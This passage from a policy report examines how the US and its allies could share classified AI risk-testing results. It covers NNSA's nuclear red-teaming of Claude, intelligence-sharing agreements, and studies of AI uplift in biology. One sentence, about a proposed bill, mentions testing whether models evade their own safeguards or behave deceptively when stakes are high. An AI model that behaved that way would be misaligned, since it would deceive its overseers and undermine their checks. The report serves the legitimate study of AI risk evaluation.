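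According to its covering letter, the redraft's revised first paragraph commits the United States and the United Kingdom "as a whole", not only the organisations on the two boards. This commitment is better read as binding every ministry to the agreement's rules than as entitling every ministry to the intelligence, because the redraft still names the boards as the parties and requires their approval for each recipient. The letter nevertheless gives a British official some support for arguing that UK AISI, as part of the government, shares in the agreement.

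In 1956, Canada, Australia and New Zealand were not parties to the agreement, but the two boards agreed not to treat them as third parties. They could take part only if their signals intelligence authorities accepted the agreement's security terms, a condition that also appears in a 1955 draft that the NSA has released. The American board promised to deal with Australian and New Zealand authorities only through London or with London's approval, and to obtain London's views before completing any arrangement with Canada. The NSA's web page for the documents, *UKUSA Agreement Release*, now calls all three countries "Second Parties".

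The partnership has since grown well beyond signals intelligence, and the governments that made Five Eyes commitments on AI in 2026 used the name in that broader sense. Up to 2024, an AI institute that wanted an American biological finding would have gained little by citing UKUSA. Defence scientists in the institute's own government had more relevant connections.

### Five Eyes defence science and biological defence

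The Technical Cooperation Program began with a 1957 declaration in which President Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed to pool more of their countries' scientific work. Canada joined almost immediately, Australia in 1965 and New Zealand in 1969, giving the programme the same five members as Five Eyes. Defence research organisations, including Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, use it to exchange results, compare programmes and run joint trials. One group works on defence against chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The governments confined the programme to non-atomic military research, which keeps nuclear weapons data out of it.

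Four of the five countries, all but New Zealand, also have a memorandum of understanding on chemical, biological and radiological defence. Britain, Canada and the United States concluded it in 2000, and Australia joined later. It covers the research, development and purchase of defence equipment, such as detectors and protective clothing, and allows the four governments to share development costs.

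Both arrangements bring together cleared biological defence specialists, whom AI institutes generally lack. A US defence scientist who had tested a model's knowledge of biology would find colleagues in the programme able to judge the result. The programme, which covers research, would suit that discussion better than the memorandum, because the memorandum's equipment, such as detectors and protective clothing, has little to do with commercial chatbots.

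The scientist would still need approval to disclose the finding, and originator control could then stop the British laboratory from passing it to UK AISI. One part of the British government might know the result of an American test while the part responsible for testing AI models did not. UK AISI could avoid this by asking the laboratory to request American consent from the start, but only if it knew the finding existed.

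### What counts as NATO information

NATO members protect one another's secrets under the *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty* (1997), which they concluded in Brussels on 6 March 1997 and which took effect on 16 August 1998. In the preamble of the English text, also available in a Latvian government copy (Likumi.lv, *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty*), the parties act both on their own behalf and on NATO's. Joining NATO does not automatically make a country a party to the agreement. Sweden, which had just joined NATO, acceded separately in July 2024 and became bound on 2 August, according to the Swedish foreign ministry's *Avtal mellan parterna i nordatlantiska fördraget om informationssäkerhet* (2024).

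The agreement covers marked classified information that NATO produces, that a member submits to NATO, or that one member gives another in support of a NATO programme, project or contract. An annex (Estonia's Riigi Teataja, *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty*, 1997) defines NATO as the organisation itself and the bodies that come under its two status agreements of the early 1950s. A member's own ministry or AI institute is not a NATO body, and a secret does not become NATO information just because a NATO country owns it.

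If a US agency tests a model for biological risk, the finding is therefore an American secret until US officials release it to NATO. The executive order treats an international organisation as a foreign government, so officials have to authorise the release as they would for a single country. A finding released to the whole alliance could reach people with the right clearance and a need to know in any of its 32 member countries, so an American official who would readily tell the British may hesitate to tell every member.

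NATO's security policy, which the allies adopted in 2002 and have since revised, applies to the finding from then on. NATO has four classification levels of its own, from NATO Restricted to COSMIC Top Secret, and each country must have a national authority to enforce the rules. The Canadian government's summary, CIISD's *North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO)*, explains that members make every effort to maintain the classification that the originating country chose. Canada could not lower an American finding's classification on its own so that its AI institute could use it, even if it judged the finding less sensitive than its marking suggested.

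The parties also agreed to use the information only for purposes connected with the North Atlantic Treaty. Protecting troops against a biological attack is clearly such a purpose, and military planners might need to know what an enemy could learn from commercial models. A ministry deciding whether to regulate a chatbot would have to show a connection with the alliance's work. Officials can share test findings more simply under a bilateral agreement, and the 1997 agreement leaves the parties free to make other agreements covering their own information.

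### Bilateral agreements and the agreement with the EU

Britain has had a general security agreement with the United States since 1961. Because it is not limited to nuclear weapons or signals intelligence, it is the most natural basis for protecting an American biological finding shared with Britain. UK AISI could in principle receive a Secret finding under it, if US officials authorised the disclosure and the British government confirmed that the recipients had clearances. The Department of Defense requires that confirmation, which it calls a security assurance, before its officials disclose classified military information to any foreign national.

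The agreements with Washington's main Asian partners focus on the armed forces. South Korea signed one on protecting classified military information in 1987, and Japan did so in August 2007. Singapore has had a general security agreement with the United States since the early 1980s, used mainly for defence cooperation. If the Defense Department produced a biological finding, officials could probably share it with the Japanese or South Korean defence ministry under these agreements. The agreements are much less suited to sharing a civilian US agency's finding with a civilian institute in Tokyo or Seoul, and the governments might prefer to agree on separate terms for that.

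American officials must still justify each disclosure to Japan, despite a security agreement between the two countries. A U.S. Forces Japan instruction allows staff to share classified military information only where there is "a clearly defined advantage to the United States". Japan has meanwhile widened the group of people who can receive secrets. In May 2024 its parliament passed a law that created clearances for economic security information, including for employees of private companies. The law makes it more plausible that AI specialists outside the defence ministry could be cleared, although Japan's 2007 agreement with Washington concerns military information.

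The European Union's April 2007 agreement with the United States covers classified information that the two sides exchange, including on non-military matters, so it could protect any US agency's findings about biology, chemistry or cyber attacks. On the European side, it binds the Council, the Council's secretariat and the European Commission. The Commission includes the AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models under EU law. Member states' AI institutes are outside these institutions and would have to rely on their own governments' agreements with Washington.

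The AI Office would still be a difficult recipient. It supervises companies and, if necessary, imposes obligations on them, and a company will normally want to see the evidence for such a decision. If the evidence were an American secret, the office could not show it to the company without American consent. US officials weighing the benefits and risks of disclosure would have to consider that the finding might end up in a European court case against an American developer.

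## 2024: the first nuclear tests of a frontier model on a Top Secret system

In April 2024 NNSA specialists began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet on a Top Secret computer system. The rules for sharing nuclear secrets with allies were decades old and had not been written with a chatbot's answers in mind. The tests stayed out of the news until 14 November 2024, when Anthropic described them to Axios and said it believed no frontier model had run in a Top Secret environment before.

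NNSA planned to continue the pilot until February 2025 and to include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June. The public could already use both models, so the tests came too late to affect either release. They could still influence the safeguards Anthropic added afterwards and its decisions about later models.

### How the test worked

An outside tester normally questions a model over the internet while it runs on the developer's servers. NNSA could not do this because the company would have received every sensitive question. The model had to run inside a system approved for classified work.

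Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, to prepare Claude for government use. It also had a commercial reason to do this, because a week before the Axios story it had launched a partnership with AWS and the data analysis company Palantir to offer Claude to US intelligence agencies. A developer without government customers would probably have needed much longer to deliver a model for testing.

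NNSA's own staff questioned the model. Wendin Smith, who spoke for the agency, ran its counterterrorism and counterproliferation work. Teresa Robbins, then NNSA's acting administrator, wrote in *Testimony Statement of Teresa Robbins* (2025) that this part of the agency keeps specialists on call to assess and defeat improvised nuclear devices. Its staff therefore have practice judging what a hostile group might manage to build, and red-teaming requires similar judgment.

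It is less clear whether the testers could type Restricted Data into the system, because approval for Top Secret material does not automatically cover nuclear weapons data. NNSA did not have a cloud environment with "enterprise authorization" for such data until 2026, according to FedScoop. The testers in 2024 probably either worked under a narrower approval or kept Restricted Data out of their questions. Keeping it out of the questions would not necessarily have kept it off the system, because a correct answer from Claude about weapon design could itself have been Restricted Data.

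Anthropic received only NNSA's high-level results and, later, the list of risk indicators behind its filter. The company also had reason to withhold information, because it had to protect its users' data. Anthropic wrote that the hardest part of the joint work was "bridging the gap between a national security agency and a private AI company", rather than any technical problem.

Anthropic told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. It presumably meant methods and general lessons, since it did not disclose the pilot's results and NNSA had no reason to give it transcripts it could share.

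The company's later system cards do not report NNSA's results either, so a reader cannot tell whether a newer model gave more dangerous help than Claude 3 Sonnet did. An allied AI institute can learn from these public accounts that a test took place, but it could not ask NNSA a useful question without knowing which version of the model the specialists tested, for how long, and what they compared it with.

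### The 2024 memorandum's nuclear clause

On 24 October 2024, three weeks before the Axios story, President Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on AI*, which told US agencies how to test and use advanced AI. Section 3.3(f)(iii) assigned nuclear and radiological testing to the Energy Department, acting mainly through NNSA and in close coordination with CAISI (then called the US AI Safety Institute) and the National Security Agency (NSA). The memorandum turned a pilot with one company into a standing task with deadlines.

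| Deadline | Date, counting from 24 October 2024 | Task for the Energy Department |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 21 February 2025 | Seek to develop the capability for "rapid systematic testing" of models for nuclear and radiological risk |
| 180 days | 22 April 2025 | Use that capability to complete initial evaluations of a frontier model |
| 270 days, then at least yearly | 21 July 2025 | Send the president an assessment covering each evaluation of the previous 12 months |

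The memorandum required infrastructure for both classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use Restricted Data and classified threat information. The US government could in principle give an allied institute an unclassified test, including the questions, and the institute could run it on the same model and compare scores. But the government could share a test built on Restricted Data only through the narrow routes in the Atomic Energy Act.

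NNSA was also to create and regularly update automated evaluations, and to develop an interface through which human experts could question a model. Nuclear weapons specialists are scarce and developers release models often, so software that puts the same questions to every new model can help the specialists decide what to examine. Updating the questions keeps the test difficult as models improve, but it also makes old and new scores hard to compare.

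The memorandum also required the "technical and legal tooling" to move models quickly and securely into these facilities. It covered the government's own models, proprietary models and open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to download. NNSA can copy an open-weight model without permission, but for a proprietary model it needs an agreement with the developer that settles who may see the model, what happens to the copy afterwards and what the company learns from the test. The first pilot depended on a willing company with a suitable cloud partner, and the White House evidently wanted a process that would work for other companies too.

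The memorandum also required the department to finish each initial evaluation within 30 days of the model becoming available to NNSA "at an appropriate classification level". Delays in getting the model onto a classified system therefore did not count toward the limit. If a developer took three months to deliver a model, the evaluation could still meet the deadline, perhaps long after the public had begun using the model.

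NNSA had to test models without significant modifications and, where appropriate, with changes that could improve their performance, such as fine-tuning (further training on selected material). Testing an unmodified model shows what an ordinary user might get from it, while testing a fine-tuned one gives a better idea of what a capable government might get if it stole the model or the developer published it.

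In its yearly assessment for the president, the department had to summarise the findings, recommend any corrective action and judge whether the testing methods were good enough. Its recommendations could include steps to prevent the unauthorised disclosure of Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. So the White House had considered that a commercial model might produce information that the law treats as secret. It left the department to recommend a response, and did not say whether a model that did so would itself count as classified matter.

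The memorandum did not require anyone to publish the assessment, which the national security adviser received on the president's behalf. A presidential document that combined weapons data, intelligence and a company's confidential information would be difficult to release, even to Britain.

### Who else could receive the results

Agencies that tested AI models had to share the results with CAISI within 30 days of finishing, "consistent with applicable protections for classified and controlled information". The rule gave the civilian institute a new claim on NNSA's findings. But the qualification let NNSA withhold Restricted Data from staff who lacked the right clearance, and most of the useful results from testing a model for nuclear risk may be Restricted Data.

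The memorandum also made CAISI the government's main channel for warning a developer that a model could significantly harm public safety, whichever agency had found the problem. If NNSA found that a model gave dangerous nuclear help, the warning would go through an institute whose testing was unclassified. To pass it on, CAISI would need either cleared staff or a sanitised summary. In Anthropic's account of the pilot, NNSA dealt with the company directly, which is simpler and reveals the finding to fewer people.

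The nuclear clause named no foreign recipient. Elsewhere, the memorandum required the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to consider "barriers to sharing AI models and related insights with allies and partners" when they revised their policies, but this concerned the agencies' own use of AI. It did not direct NNSA to share test findings, and no presidential memorandum could have removed the Atomic Energy Act's conditions for Restricted Data.

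### What officials have disclosed since

The Department of Energy publicly accepted the task the day after the memorandum, writing in *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) that NNSA would lead the evaluation of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk on behalf of the whole US government. But all three deadlines fell after President Trump took office in January 2025. When Axios reported the pilot, it was unclear whether such partnerships would survive the change of administration.

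The testing continued. Robbins told a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee in May 2025 that NNSA was using "innovative red-teaming techniques" to reduce the risk that an adversary or non-state group would use AI to develop a weapon of mass destruction. She also listed AI among the technologies that could make nuclear expertise easier to acquire. Later that year, Anthropic wrote that it was still working with NNSA on evaluations. The Department of Energy's web page *AI: Strengthening National Security at DOE* continued to describe NNSA as the government's lead.

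Robbins's successor gave Congress even less detail. In April 2026, Williams (2026) wrote in *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* that the counterterrorism and counterproliferation programme carries out technical assessments of "emergent nuclear weapon challenges, advanced fuel cycles, and applications of AI" for the Pentagon and other agencies. "Applications of AI" could mean tests of commercial chatbots, studies of how other governments use AI in weapons work, or both. He requested $651 million for the programme, but that also pays for emergency teams, training and exercises, so the figure doesn't show how much NNSA spends on testing models.

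Neither official reported a result, so public sources don't show whether NNSA met the memorandum's deadlines. NNSA had a head start because the pilot had begun testing a frontier model six months before the memorandum and was expected to finish in the month of the 120-day deadline. But the memorandum asked for much more than questioning one company's models. It called for a permanent facility that could quickly test models from any developer. The cloud environment of 2026 could help testers, but NNSA presented it as support for the Genesis Mission, a programme that uses AI for scientific discovery.

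On 29 July 2026 Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, introduced a bill in Congress to give nuclear testing of AI models a firmer legal basis. It would create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program in the Energy Department, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026). Companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI development over the previous five years would have to provide secure access and technical information, according to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*. Under the 2024 memorandum, developers take part voluntarily.

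The bill would have the department's laboratories check whether a model can generate sensitive nuclear information or evade its own safeguards, and whether it behaves deceptively or unpredictably when the stakes are high. The department would report to Congress on trends, capabilities and risks within a year, then annually during the seven-year programme. Allied governments might gain more from those reports than from the memorandum's assessments for the president, because a department that reports regularly to Congress usually has to prepare some material for a wider audience.

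### The TRAINS Taskforce

On 20 November 2024, six days after Axios described the pilot, CAISI announced a group to coordinate this work across the government, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce (Department of Energy, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, 2024). CAISI chaired the taskforce, whose members were to develop evaluation methods and benchmarks together and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. Their work was to cover nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

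The Energy Department took part along with ten of its national laboratories: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia design and maintain the components of US nuclear weapons, so their staff can judge a model's answers on that subject. The Defense Department's participants included its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA. The Department of Homeland Security took part through its cybersecurity agency, and the health department through the National Institutes of Health.

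Some of the representatives specialised in AI rather than weapons. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory sent Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist who worked on AI literacy, and Nathan Hodas, who led its investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024). Baweja expected the taskforce to evaluate models before their release and help determine whether people could use them for harm. Both were reasonable choices for a body that designs tests, although they would need colleagues from the weapons programme to judge a model's answers in a nuclear test.

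TRAINS formally connected CAISI to agencies that hold classified threat information and weapons data. It did not change who could see that information, and an agency could take part in a joint exercise without showing the others its most sensitive questions. No allied government belonged to the taskforce. A foreign AI institute would have to ask CAISI what the members had found, and CAISI would still be bound by originator control.

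CAISI announced the taskforce just before it hosted its foreign counterparts in San Francisco for the first meeting of an international network of AI institutes. It was building relationships with these institutes and, at the same time, with security agencies that could tell it secrets the foreign institutes generally could not receive.

### Whether a chatbot adds anything to a nuclear threat

Anthropic argues that a private company has difficulty evaluating nuclear risk alone because the relevant information is so sensitive. Its staff can tell that a model's answer sounds confident, but they cannot reliably tell whether it is correct, and a wrong answer may harmlessly mislead a would-be attacker. The people who know the correct answers mostly work for governments, and their assessments of a model's answers can be as secret as the correct answers themselves.

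That argument establishes who should run a test and why the results need protection, but it does not show that models increase the danger. Scientists solved the basic problem of building a nuclear weapon in the 1940s, and nine countries have built one since, so critics doubt that a chatbot trained on public text would help much.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, made this objection in Gault's WIRED article *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (2025). Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, regards Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help someone build a nuclear weapon as a magic trick and security theatre. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, a filter to stop it revealing them is pointless.

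Khlaaf's objection is strong against the idea that a model might recite a classified document, but weaker against the possibility that it could select and combine public facts, correct a user's mistakes and explain what a specialist would take for granted. The judge in the Progressive case thought Morland had done much the same in his article. A test by specialists is a sensible way to find out whether a particular model can do this, and it could equally confirm that Khlaaf is right.

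The filter does not settle the question either. NNSA could have drawn up its list of warning signs because Claude gave dangerous answers, or as a precaution in case a later model did. Anthropic has not published the evidence that would show which.

Another doubt is how much knowledge itself matters. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, held workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation on the security of civilian nuclear facilities and materials. Its *Research Update* (2026) concludes that the main obstacle for a malicious group is access to high-quality nuclear material, not hazardous knowledge. It suggests that protecting facilities and materials better may therefore matter more than focusing on what models can do.

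The Forum's members sell AI models and have an interest in saying the problem lies elsewhere, but NNSA's own programme partly supports their view. Williams's budget request included $266 million to reduce stocks of weapons-usable material and $391 million to secure nuclear and radioactive material around the world, and he counted 7,347 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium that NNSA had removed or confirmed as disposed of. This spending shows that the agency running the AI tests still treats material as a central barrier. It does not prove that knowledge is unimportant, since removing uranium from a foreign reactor costs far more than questioning a chatbot.

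How much the point about material matters depends on the user. A terrorist group without material gains little from a better explanation of weapon design. A government that already has material would find an explanation more useful, but it probably has its own physicists. The uplift would be largest for a group or state that had acquired material but lacked expertise, which is uncommon but serious. Red-teaming is not well suited to measuring that uplift. The specialists can establish that an answer is correct, but measuring uplift would take a human trial, which for nuclear weapons would be hard to justify and probably impossible to publish.

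Secrecy makes the dispute difficult to resolve. The reasoning behind the "no comment" policy also applies to reassuring results, because if NNSA regularly announced them, its silence about the next model would suggest a problem. An allied government deciding whether to pay for its own nuclear tests of AI models does so without knowing whether the American tests have ever found one.

The Forum's workshops identified an area where allies depend less on American secrets. The experts there acknowledged that progress on weapons development is hard without highly classified information, so they studied earlier stages, such as the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of a facility. They thought AI might speed up existing threats, for example by making it easier to gather scattered public information about a site, but regarded this judgment as preliminary. Much of the information needed to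 test for this is also sensitive or classified, but in Canada or Japan the national authorities and operators of nuclear power stations hold it themselves, and an AI institute can ask them for it without Washington's consent.

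## 2024 to 2026: testing for biological risk, partly in secret

An AI institute testing a model's knowledge of biology can find most of the experts it needs in universities. Virologists and molecular biologists work in every allied country, publish their methods in journals and can judge many of a model's answers without classified information. Nuclear weapons specialists, however, mostly work for a few governments, so other countries cannot easily replace NNSA's judgment of a model. By late 2026 companies, non-profits and public laboratories had published a good deal about how much AI helps people with laboratory biology. The US government had also planned classified biological tests, but it has disclosed almost nothing about them.

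### Why biology took another path

Biological information is not born secret, and the executive order on classification does not let officials classify a company's own results. A developer, university or charity can therefore test a model's biological capabilities and publish what it finds. Scientists need detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens to develop vaccines and treat patients, and they have published so much of it that no government could withdraw it now. Nuclear weapon design has few uses outside a weapons programme, so it was much easier to keep secret from the start.

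Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, treats nuclear and biological risk differently. In a pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience attempted a standard genetic engineering exercise. Some had an AI reasoning model and the others had only the internet. The researchers published the study openly. If they had asked untrained employees to design a nuclear weapon with a chatbot's help, the results would very probably have been Restricted Data.

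Private testers seem to respect the same boundary. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, describes a test in which people with little training wrote attack plans, with and without a model, for specialists to grade. The chemical and biological scenarios ran from obtaining materials through production to use. The nuclear scenario covered obtaining material, moving it and crossing a border, but not making a weapon. The researchers say they based that scenario on real cases, and its scope also kept them away from the information that the Atomic Energy Act protects most strictly. Radiological weapons were the only category in which they confirmed an uplift both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

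Non-profits publish the kind of comparison between AI and human experts that NNSA would withhold in the nuclear field. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compared AI agents, which carry out computer tasks on their own, and biologists with doctorates. The agents matched or beat the biologists on well-documented procedures but had more mixed results on tasks that required creativity.

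Biologists still withhold some information, but mostly by choice. The 2024 memorandum directed the National Science Foundation to bring research institutions and scientific publishers together to write voluntary standards for publishing biological and chemical AI models. For the largest public trial of AI help in a laboratory, a private advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts weighed the risks and authorised publication, a decision that an Energy Department official would have made in the nuclear field. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board. One of these funders was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell AI models.

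### The 2024 memorandum's biological clause

Section 3.3(g) of the memorandum committed the US government to "advance classified evaluations" of how far AI models could create or worsen deliberate chemical and biological threats. The White House asked for much less here than in the nuclear clause, and allowed more time.

| | Nuclear and radiological risk | Chemical and biological risk |
|---|---|---|
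| First task | Seek to develop a testing capability within 120 days | Write a roadmap for future classified tests within 210 days (by 22 May 2025) |
| First tests | Complete initial evaluations within 180 days | No date |
| Facilities | Infrastructure for both classified and unclassified tests | An Energy Department pilot project within 270 days (by 21 July 2025) |
| Regular reporting | An assessment for the president at least once a year | No separate assessment |

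NNSA had already been testing a model for nuclear risk for six months, and it held most of the expertise the testing needed. No single agency had that much of the expertise in biology, so the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and CAISI had to write the roadmap together, in consultation with the Pentagon. CAISI also had to seek voluntary, unclassified tests of at least two frontier models before their release, covering biological and chemical weapons among other risks. Its deadline for this was a month before the classified roadmap was due.

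The roadmap also had to address how to ensure that tests "are not misconstrued as offensive capability development", a problem absent from the nuclear clause. The United States openly has nuclear weapons, so NNSA reveals little about the country's intentions by questioning a chatbot about them. But the country gave up biological weapons decades ago, and the Biological Weapons Convention forbids its parties to develop them. Foreign governments could wrongly conclude that a secret facility where officials press a model for help with pathogens is the start of a weapons programme. Secrecy makes that misunderstanding more likely. Allies who knew what the tests involved could help to correct it, which gives Washington a reason to brief them that is unrelated to their own testing.

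The US government has not published the roadmap, and there is no public sign of the pilot project. The roadmap was to go to the president's national security adviser, so officials could have finished it without announcing it. They could also have done some of the work through the TRAINS taskforce, whose remit included chemical and biological security. The clearest public evidence of such work is Anthropic's brief statement that CAISI and other government partners red-teamed Claude Opus 4.6 on biology for a week.

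On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". Any finished roadmap could well have been rescinded too. The new memorandum's public text assigns no agency to test commercial models for chemical or biological risk, so an allied official who asks about biological testing can no longer cite even a public instruction that it should take place. A classified annex, due within 90 days, could contain such an assignment. Biden's nuclear clause also lapsed, but NNSA had two years of practice and relationships with developers to fall back on.

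### What governments keep back

Officials have good reason to withhold the scoring guides for particular pathogens, because a guide lists what a good plan must contain and a hostile reader could use it as a checklist. The UK AI Security Institute publishes its scoring scale but not these lists. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, explains that the institute marks laboratory plans from 1 to 10 and that a plan scoring below 5 lacks something essential. The report omits the details of high-risk tasks, including their names. For example, it reports that models overtook human experts on three image-based troubleshooting tasks in mid-2025 without identifying the tasks.

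Information about where a model fails is almost as sensitive. If a government announced that a model handled every stage of a process except one, a hostile user would know what to look up elsewhere. The model's developer needs the same information to decide which safeguards to strengthen. A government can tell the developer in confidence, but making the information public would help an attacker at least as much as the developer.

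Threat intelligence usually has the strongest case for classification because it can expose a source. Every misuse test makes assumptions about the attacker, but published tests often leave them vague. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that testers specify the attacker's technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A university can invent a plausible profile, but an intelligence service may be able to profile a real group, which would learn a great deal from seeing the profile.

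Governments can withhold any of this without classifying it. A civilian institute can leave a task out of its report and still share it with another institute under an ordinary confidentiality agreement. Once an official classifies the task, the usual conditions for sharing secrets abroad apply.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Most published tests of AI and biology measure what a model knows or what a person can write down. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested what beginners could do in a laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

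The participants came to a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus, without instruction in methods or a list of the right materials. The people judging their samples did not know which group had produced them. The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the researchers obtained versions without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges.

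The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the models made no detectable difference on this measure. The group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but that gap narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. In an unplanned analysis combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly hindered participants or substantially helped them.

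So few participants succeeded that the main result is weak evidence that the models were useless. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. They later calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The more detailed measurements favour the AI group a little more, since it was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps, although it did not reliably get more people to the end.

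The participants' behaviour helps to explain the modest effect. In one task the models often gave wrong answers that a beginner could not recognise as wrong. Two-fifths of the people with AI never showed the model a photograph of their work, and those who used the models more did no better in the one task where the researchers checked. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because video conveys manual skills better than text. Over the eight weeks, people with AI grew less confident that it was helping them, while people without it increasingly believed they were missing out.

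Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. They supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants completed separate exercises rather than one continuous project. Developers have also since released much stronger models. The trial is still a useful check on benchmarks, because models of the same generation were already outscoring experts on written tests.

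### UK AISI's biological testing

UK AISI's published figures look considerably more worrying, largely because they measure different things. Its December 2025 report draws on two years of tests of more than 30 models. On two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, experts with doctorates or equivalent experience averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models scored up to 60% higher. On questions about what had gone wrong in an experiment, the experts averaged 44% in biology, and the leading models scored almost 90% higher.

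UK AISI also ran an uplift study on a written virology task. Non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan compared with non-experts using only the internet (plausible range 2.8 to 7.9). This is consistent with the Boston trial, because a model can quickly produce a sound plan for somebody who lacks the skill to carry it out. Laboratory checks on some of the AI-written plans confirmed that they could work, presumably if carried out by people with more practice.

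The two bodies of evidence come closer to conflicting on practical work. UK AISI reported that in its internal studies novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gave no numbers, and keen participants may both ask more questions and work more carefully, which could explain the link. Until AISI publishes the design, Hong and colleagues' finding that heavier use made no difference deserves more weight, though it comes from a single task.

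According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has roughly 100 staff, including people from the British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. This mix helps it judge what it can safely publish. In 2026 it released evaluations of the cyber capabilities of named models, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. *Updates on AISI's work*, an index of its posts that runs to late October, lists no equivalent for biology that year. The likeliest explanation is that it would be unwise for a government to publish a ranking of current products by how well they help with pathogens.

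UK AISI's two biology posts of October 2026 deal with safeguards instead. In one, the institute assessed whether developers can make an open-weight protein model safer by removing certain data before training. The method was effective and selective, but further training by a user might undo it. In the other, the institute tested whether AI coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can do so reliably, restricting access to such a tool offers little protection once its makers have described it in a paper.

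### Where developers draw the line

Developers compare this kind of evidence with thresholds in their safety policies. Zhang explains that developers promise in these policies to apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated capability. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In 2026 the company judged that its models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

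The second half of that judgment is much less certain than the first. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. It added, in a passage that Zhang quotes, that ruling out that a model has reached the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". Because its automated tests are largely saturated, the company has to rely on experts' opinions of how large the remaining gap is, and those opinions differed widely in its September 2026 exercise.

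Companies also measure different things. Amazon limited its biological participants to people with at least one relevant college course and no completed degree, and counted only scenarios with 100 or more casualties. Anthropic gave twenty people with doctorates a planning exercise. Even if each design is reasonable, the companies' conclusions may not be comparable, and each comes from a company that wants to sell the model.

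Open-weight models also weaken the thresholds, because restricting a closed model offers less protection if anybody can download a similar one. Zhang recounts that in 2025 OpenAI tested its own open-weight model on practical knowledge relevant to biological risk, and it scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. Several Chinese open-weight models did about as well. One advantage for an allied institute is that it can download an open-weight model and test it with its safeguards removed, without asking the developer or Washington.

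### What a classified test could add

A classified test could study a real attacker instead of a hypothetical one. The Boston trial recorded how students performed when given a laboratory. If intelligence showed that a particular group already had a trained biologist but kept failing at one kind of work, testers could check whether a model supplied the missing skill. They might find that a model that beats professors on a question set gives the group little help, or that a mediocre-looking model gives it a worrying amount.

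Classified testing could also use pathogens and problems that open studies avoid. Hong and colleagues used a stand-in instead, and UK AISI publishes only the general level of its harder tasks. Government defence scientists can write questions about the agents that concern them most and check the answers against unpublished work. How much this adds depends on how much of the decisive knowledge is unpublished. Outsiders cannot judge that, but it is surely less than in the nuclear case.

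Secrecy would not make practical skill easier to measure, because that takes large numbers of beginners, and requiring clearances makes them hard to recruit. Los Alamos avoided this problem by using its own employees, but such a pilot is small. The best evidence about novices is therefore likely to remain public, and classified work will mostly concern particular groups, pathogens and models.

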